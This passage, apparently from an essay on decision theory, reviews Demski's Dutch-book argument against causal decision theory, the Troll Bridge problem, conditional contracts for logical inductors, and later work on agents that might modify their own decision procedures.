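3. As the agent chooses, the bookie offers 50 cents to buy the contract back. The agent now evaluates its options by counterfactuals. If it took one box, it would expect $2, so the contract would pay nothing. If it took both, the contract would also pay nothing. The agent sells.
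4. The agent has paid $1 and got 50 cents back, so it has lost 50 cents whichever boxes it takes.

The same method works for any action *a* that has a positive probability and two different values. Write cdt(*a*) for its counterfactual expectation and edt(*a*) for its conditional expectation. The bookie sells a contract that pays the difference between U and cdt(*a*) if the agent does *a*, and chooses the direction of the bet so that the agent values it beforehand at

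P(*a*) · |cdt(*a*) − edt(*a*)|.

During the choice, the agent values the contract at 0. If the bookie sells it for 2*d* and buys it back for *d*, for some small enough *d*, the agent loses *d*. If the two values agree, the agent never considers the contract worth buying.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* notes that the loss is proportional to the action's probability, so an agent loses almost nothing by holding unusual beliefs about actions it rarely takes. In the example, lowering the chance of taking one box from 20% to 1% reduces the contract's value from $1.60 to about 10 cents.

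Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, reach a similar conclusion with two scenarios in which a CDT agent voluntarily loses money. In the first, the agent loses money on average from a single choice. The second extends this to a Dutch book spread over time. Their work isn't fully independent of Demski's, since Demski credits Oesterheld with helpful discussion of the revised argument. Eisenstat, who had favoured something like permissive CDT, eventually accepted Demski's argument too.

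### Objections to the bets

The bookie only needs to know the agent's two values and the probability of the action, all of which the agent knows too, so the bookie isn't exploiting inside knowledge. The bookie doesn't need to predict the choice, because the agent sells the contract back in either case.

The agent also can't say that it sensibly changed its mind, because it learns nothing between the purchase and the sale. Even if it did learn something, an agent that can foresee that it will sell at a loss whatever it learns shouldn't buy.

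A better defence is that the agent may already know what it will do. Its other actions then have probability 0, and the bets can't constrain its beliefs about them. Demski concedes this, so the argument doesn't show that the two values must always agree. He thinks realistic agents are usually unsure of their choices, and that a decision theory should also work well for them.

A reader asked Demski where this uncertainty comes from. Suppose the agent always chooses to take both boxes, but a random device makes it take one box 2% of the time. Its decision to sell the contract is part of its plan to take both boxes, and if that plan goes ahead, the contract is worthless anyway. If the device intervenes, the agent can keep the contract and collect, so it doesn't lose in every case. Demski replied that this protects the agent but not CDT, which still advises selling.

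The bets must also leave the rest of the problem unchanged. Owning a contract that pays only if you take one box could tempt you to take one box. Demski suggested making the stakes tiny, but admitted that this isn't completely convincing, because different laws of probability might apply to things we influence. According to Demski, Garrabrant holds a view like this, that probabilities suit only things we can't affect. Demski replies that theorists have achieved a great deal with probabilities without making that distinction.

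These objections limit the argument but don't defeat it. An agent that is truly unsure whether it will take an action, and assigns that action two different values, still needs to justify the difference.

### Two values that differ only in a hypothetical

EDT values crossing the bridge at −10 because of the Löbian proof, and that proof exists only because the EDT agent would obey it. An agent that would not obey the proof therefore need not value crossing at −10, even if its counterfactuals match its conditional expectations. So the bets need not make the agent avoid the bridge, although they seem to.

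Demski therefore keeps the two values separate. He wants them to agree in every situation that actually arises, but allows them to differ under a supposition, such as that PA has proved crossing fatal. His example is an agent whose counterfactual values happen to be +10 for crossing and 0 for not crossing.

We can follow this agent along the chain of worlds. Let the troll blow up the bridge if PA is inconsistent, and let the agent give that possibility a 1% chance from world 2 upwards, as before. The counterfactual value that matches is then 9.8 instead of 10:

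| World | Is PA inconsistent? | E[U \| cross] | C(U \| cross) | Action | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | undefined | 9.8 | cross | −10 |
| 1 | no | −10 | 9.8 | cross | +10 |
| 2 and above | no | 9.8 | 9.8 | cross | +10 |

The supposition comes true at world 1. The agent crossed at world 0 and got −10, so at world 1 "PA proves that crossing gives −10" is true, and the conditional expectation is −10. The agent crosses anyway, because its counterfactual value is still 9.8, and it gets 10. The sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" is therefore false at world 1, so PA doesn't prove it. Without that proof, the conditional expectation doesn't drop at higher worlds, and the conditional and counterfactual values agree in reality. To exploit the gap between them, a bookie would need the agent to be at world 1.

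A troll could blow up the bridge whenever an agent crosses whose counterfactual value for crossing differs from its conditional value. Demski thinks such a troll would just be punishing everyone who doesn't decide by EDT. Since an EDT agent doesn't cross, nobody could cross safely, and staying off would obviously be right.

The example shows that an agent can have matching values and still cross, but it doesn't explain how an agent would come to have them. With its value fixed at 9.8, this agent behaves exactly like the one-line program that always crosses. A commenter on the post didn't think an unrevisable belief in +10 was a reasonable answer, and pointed out that an agent could have an equally unrevisable belief in −10. Permissive CDT allows both agents, and the second would never cross, so its experience would never contradict its belief.

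Demski's own proposal, restrictive CDT, would add constraints that bring the two values together as the agent gains experience. The constraints can't force the values to be equal at all times, because a proof that crossing is fatal would then lower the counterfactual value too. He suggests two ways to find suitable constraints but hasn't fully worked out either.

### Experiments worth their cost

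An agent could learn its counterfactuals by testing them. Demski wants it to run an experiment when the value of the information outweighs the experiment's downsides, rather than explore at random. An agent that tries everything now and then will eventually press a button that destroys the world.

Suppose the agent faces the bridge 10,000 times. It thinks there is a 5% chance that crossing gives 10 every time and a 95% chance that it gives −10. A single crossing has an expected value of

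0.05 · 10 − 0.95 · 10 = −9.

But if the bridge holds, the agent can also cross on the other 9,999 rounds. A 5% chance of that is worth about 5,000, so the agent should try. It crosses because crossing has the highest value once future rounds are included. This is a good reason by Demski's standard, so the bridge holds. An EDT agent that has found the Löbian proof assigns zero probability to a safe crossing, so it never finds the experiment worthwhile.

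Demski expects this to make the two values converge. If the values for an action keep differing, the agent has a reason to test that action, since learning which value is right would improve its later choices. A patient agent would repeat such tests as long as the values differed. Demski assumes that the agent gets good feedback and isn't afraid of traps, meaning mistakes it can't recover from. An agent that thought the explosion might end everything could reasonably decide never to cross the bridge, and its two values might then differ forever.

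Under permissive CDT, experiments don't always settle the matter, even without traps. Demski illustrates this with a logical inductor that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly. Some traders, which I'll call physical, think the choice doesn't affect the large box. The others, the logical traders, think that taking one box gives $10 and taking both gives $1. The physical traders have most of the money, so they set the prices.

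Suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or both. The physical traders then price taking one box at $5 and taking both at $6. A logical trader bets that the first price is too low and the second too high:

| Agent's choice | Bet on taking one box | Bet on taking both | Total | Total if the market refunds the bet on the untaken action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, gets $10 | +5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
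| Both boxes, gets $1 | −5 | +5 | 0 | +5 |

The logical trader is right about the chosen action every time but makes no money. When the agent takes one box and finds $10, the physical traders conclude that the large box was full, so taking both would have given $11. They move the price of taking both from $6 to $11, and no observation can prove them wrong because the agent didn't take that option. The commenter who objected to unrevisable beliefs doubted that the price had to move this way. Demski replied that he had only tried to show that the physical traders lose and failed, and that he would be glad if they did lose.

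### Contracts that ignore the proof

The last column of the table suggests the second route. If the market refunds bets on actions that the agent doesn't take, traders can profit only by being right about the actions it does take. Conditional bets already work this way, but ordinary ones would bring back the Löbian proof.

A trader normally builds a bet on "U = 10, given that the agent crosses" from two bets. One pays if the agent crosses and gets 10. The other pays if the agent doesn't cross, which covers the trader's loss. Once PA has proved that crossing gives −10, the first bet is worthless, so the conditional probability of a safe crossing falls to 0.

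Demski would make the conditional bet a single contract that nobody can split. It pays $1 if the agent crosses and gets 10, pays nothing if the agent crosses and gets −10, and returns its price if the agent stays off. Suppose it costs 98 cents, and a trader who has seen the proof sells one:

- If the agent stays off, the trader returns the 98 cents and gains nothing.
- If the agent crosses safely, the trader pays out $1 and loses 2 cents.
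- If the bridge blows up, the trader keeps the 98 cents.

The trader profits from the proof only if a crossing actually goes wrong. If that never happens, the price of the contract can stay high despite the proof. In general, a proof of B → A no longer forces the price of "A, given B" up to $1.

Demski expects this agent to need the chicken rule, because a contract on an action with probability 0 is always refunded, so the agent learns nothing from it. The troll punishes crossing because of that rule, but the derivation still fails because the rule is no longer the only possible reason for crossing. The agent could also have crossed because of the contract's price, which is safe.

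The contracts break the ordinary definition of conditional probability. Some philosophers already reject that definition because it fails when the condition has probability 0, but Demski knows of none who reject it when the probability is positive. An agent that does so is open to a standard Dutch book. If the proof existed, a bookie could sell the agent "crosses and gets 10" contracts at 98 cents, buy the separate, worthless bet for nothing, and guarantee a profit by also betting against crossing. As with the agent in the table of worlds, Demski hopes the proof never exists, which would prevent the bookie from doing this.

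Demski admits that the idea "sounds like a huge hack". He thought someone had worked out something similar for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct it. The traders' starting wealth also matters, as it did for the rich trader who kept an agent crossing. With the wrong distribution of wealth, Demski says, the agent could still fall for the proof.

### A troll for the logic of counterfactuals

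The commenter's main objection was that separating counterfactuals from PA only moves the problem. An agent must get its counterfactuals from somewhere. Call the source X, and suppose that X works much like a logic. The original troll can't stop this agent, because a contradiction in X doesn't make PA inconsistent. But a new troll can blow up the bridge if X is inconsistent:

1. Suppose X proves that crossing would give −10.
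2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent acts on what X proves, so X must also have proved that crossing would give 10, or that it would give 0.
4. X has proved two different results for crossing, so X is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if X proves that crossing would give −10, then crossing would give −10. X can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing would give −10.

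The agent stays off the bridge, just as it did when it relied on PA. The commenter added that X needn't use explicit proofs. Any system that draws inferences may end up doing something like logic, and would then have some property like inconsistency that a troll could check.

The argument works only if X treats whatever follows from supposing that the agent crosses as something that *would* happen if it crossed, and if X can reason backward in line 3, from the crossing to the proof that led to it. Eisenstat had objected to this backward step from the start. The commenter asked for a rule of ordinary implication that fails for counterfactuals. If such a rule exists, we could remove it from the agent's logic instead of adding a second system.

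Demski answered that the argument fails if X is weak enough, and he intends X to be very weak. Counterfactuals have few constraints and may even violate logic. He wants the agent to respect logic in most of its thinking but give it less influence over its choices. This also addresses the suggestion to use a single weaker logic, since an agent that dropped the rule everywhere couldn't use it in ordinary mathematics either.

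He still called the broader worry serious. A learning system that starts without any logic has no trouble at the bridge, but it becomes vulnerable if it comes to believe strongly in something like PA. He also conceded that he was only "making the definition of rational agent broad enough that crossing is permissible". If he thinks following the bridge proof is actually irrational, he should be able to rule out agents that do so, but he wrote that he didn't "have any proposal for that."

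The commenter pressed this point, arguing that if nobody can identify a bad inference in the bridge argument, a system that learns to make good inferences should learn to make this one. They saw little reason to expect a "right" set of starting beliefs to prevent it. Demski suggested that the bad inference was the step from "the agent doesn't both cross and get 10" to "crossing has no chance of giving 10". The commenter thought this merely restated his proposal, but accepted that an agent that starts out believing crossing gives +10 succeeds, and that this is enough to show that crossing can be rational.

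I think that division is fair, because it leaves Demski with an agent that may cross but no argument that the agent that refuses has made a mistake.

### Work since 2021

Demski wrote in 2021 that he had considered the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", if the mathematics worked out. He later said in the comments that he should have put this more modestly. He listed the missing pieces, including a proof that the two values converge and a version of the contracts that works. Another reader has since described a theory that crosses the bridge and avoids the Dutch book, but had not fully formalised it and said it doesn't cover learning.

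Demski also asked whether an agent with separate counterfactuals would keep its decision procedure if it could rewrite its own code. He suspected that permissive CDT would do badly on this test, because an agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem has a reason to change itself first. In 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched proofs that certain agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. But those agents evaluate their options by conditional expectations, so the results don't supply the separate counterfactuals Demski needs for the Troll Bridge problem.

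The proofs also assume a fair problem, which rules out a troll that inspects an agent's beliefs before deciding whether to blow up the bridge. Demski and colleagues only conjecture about which further conditions would be enough for agents that are uncertain about mathematics, such as logical inductors.
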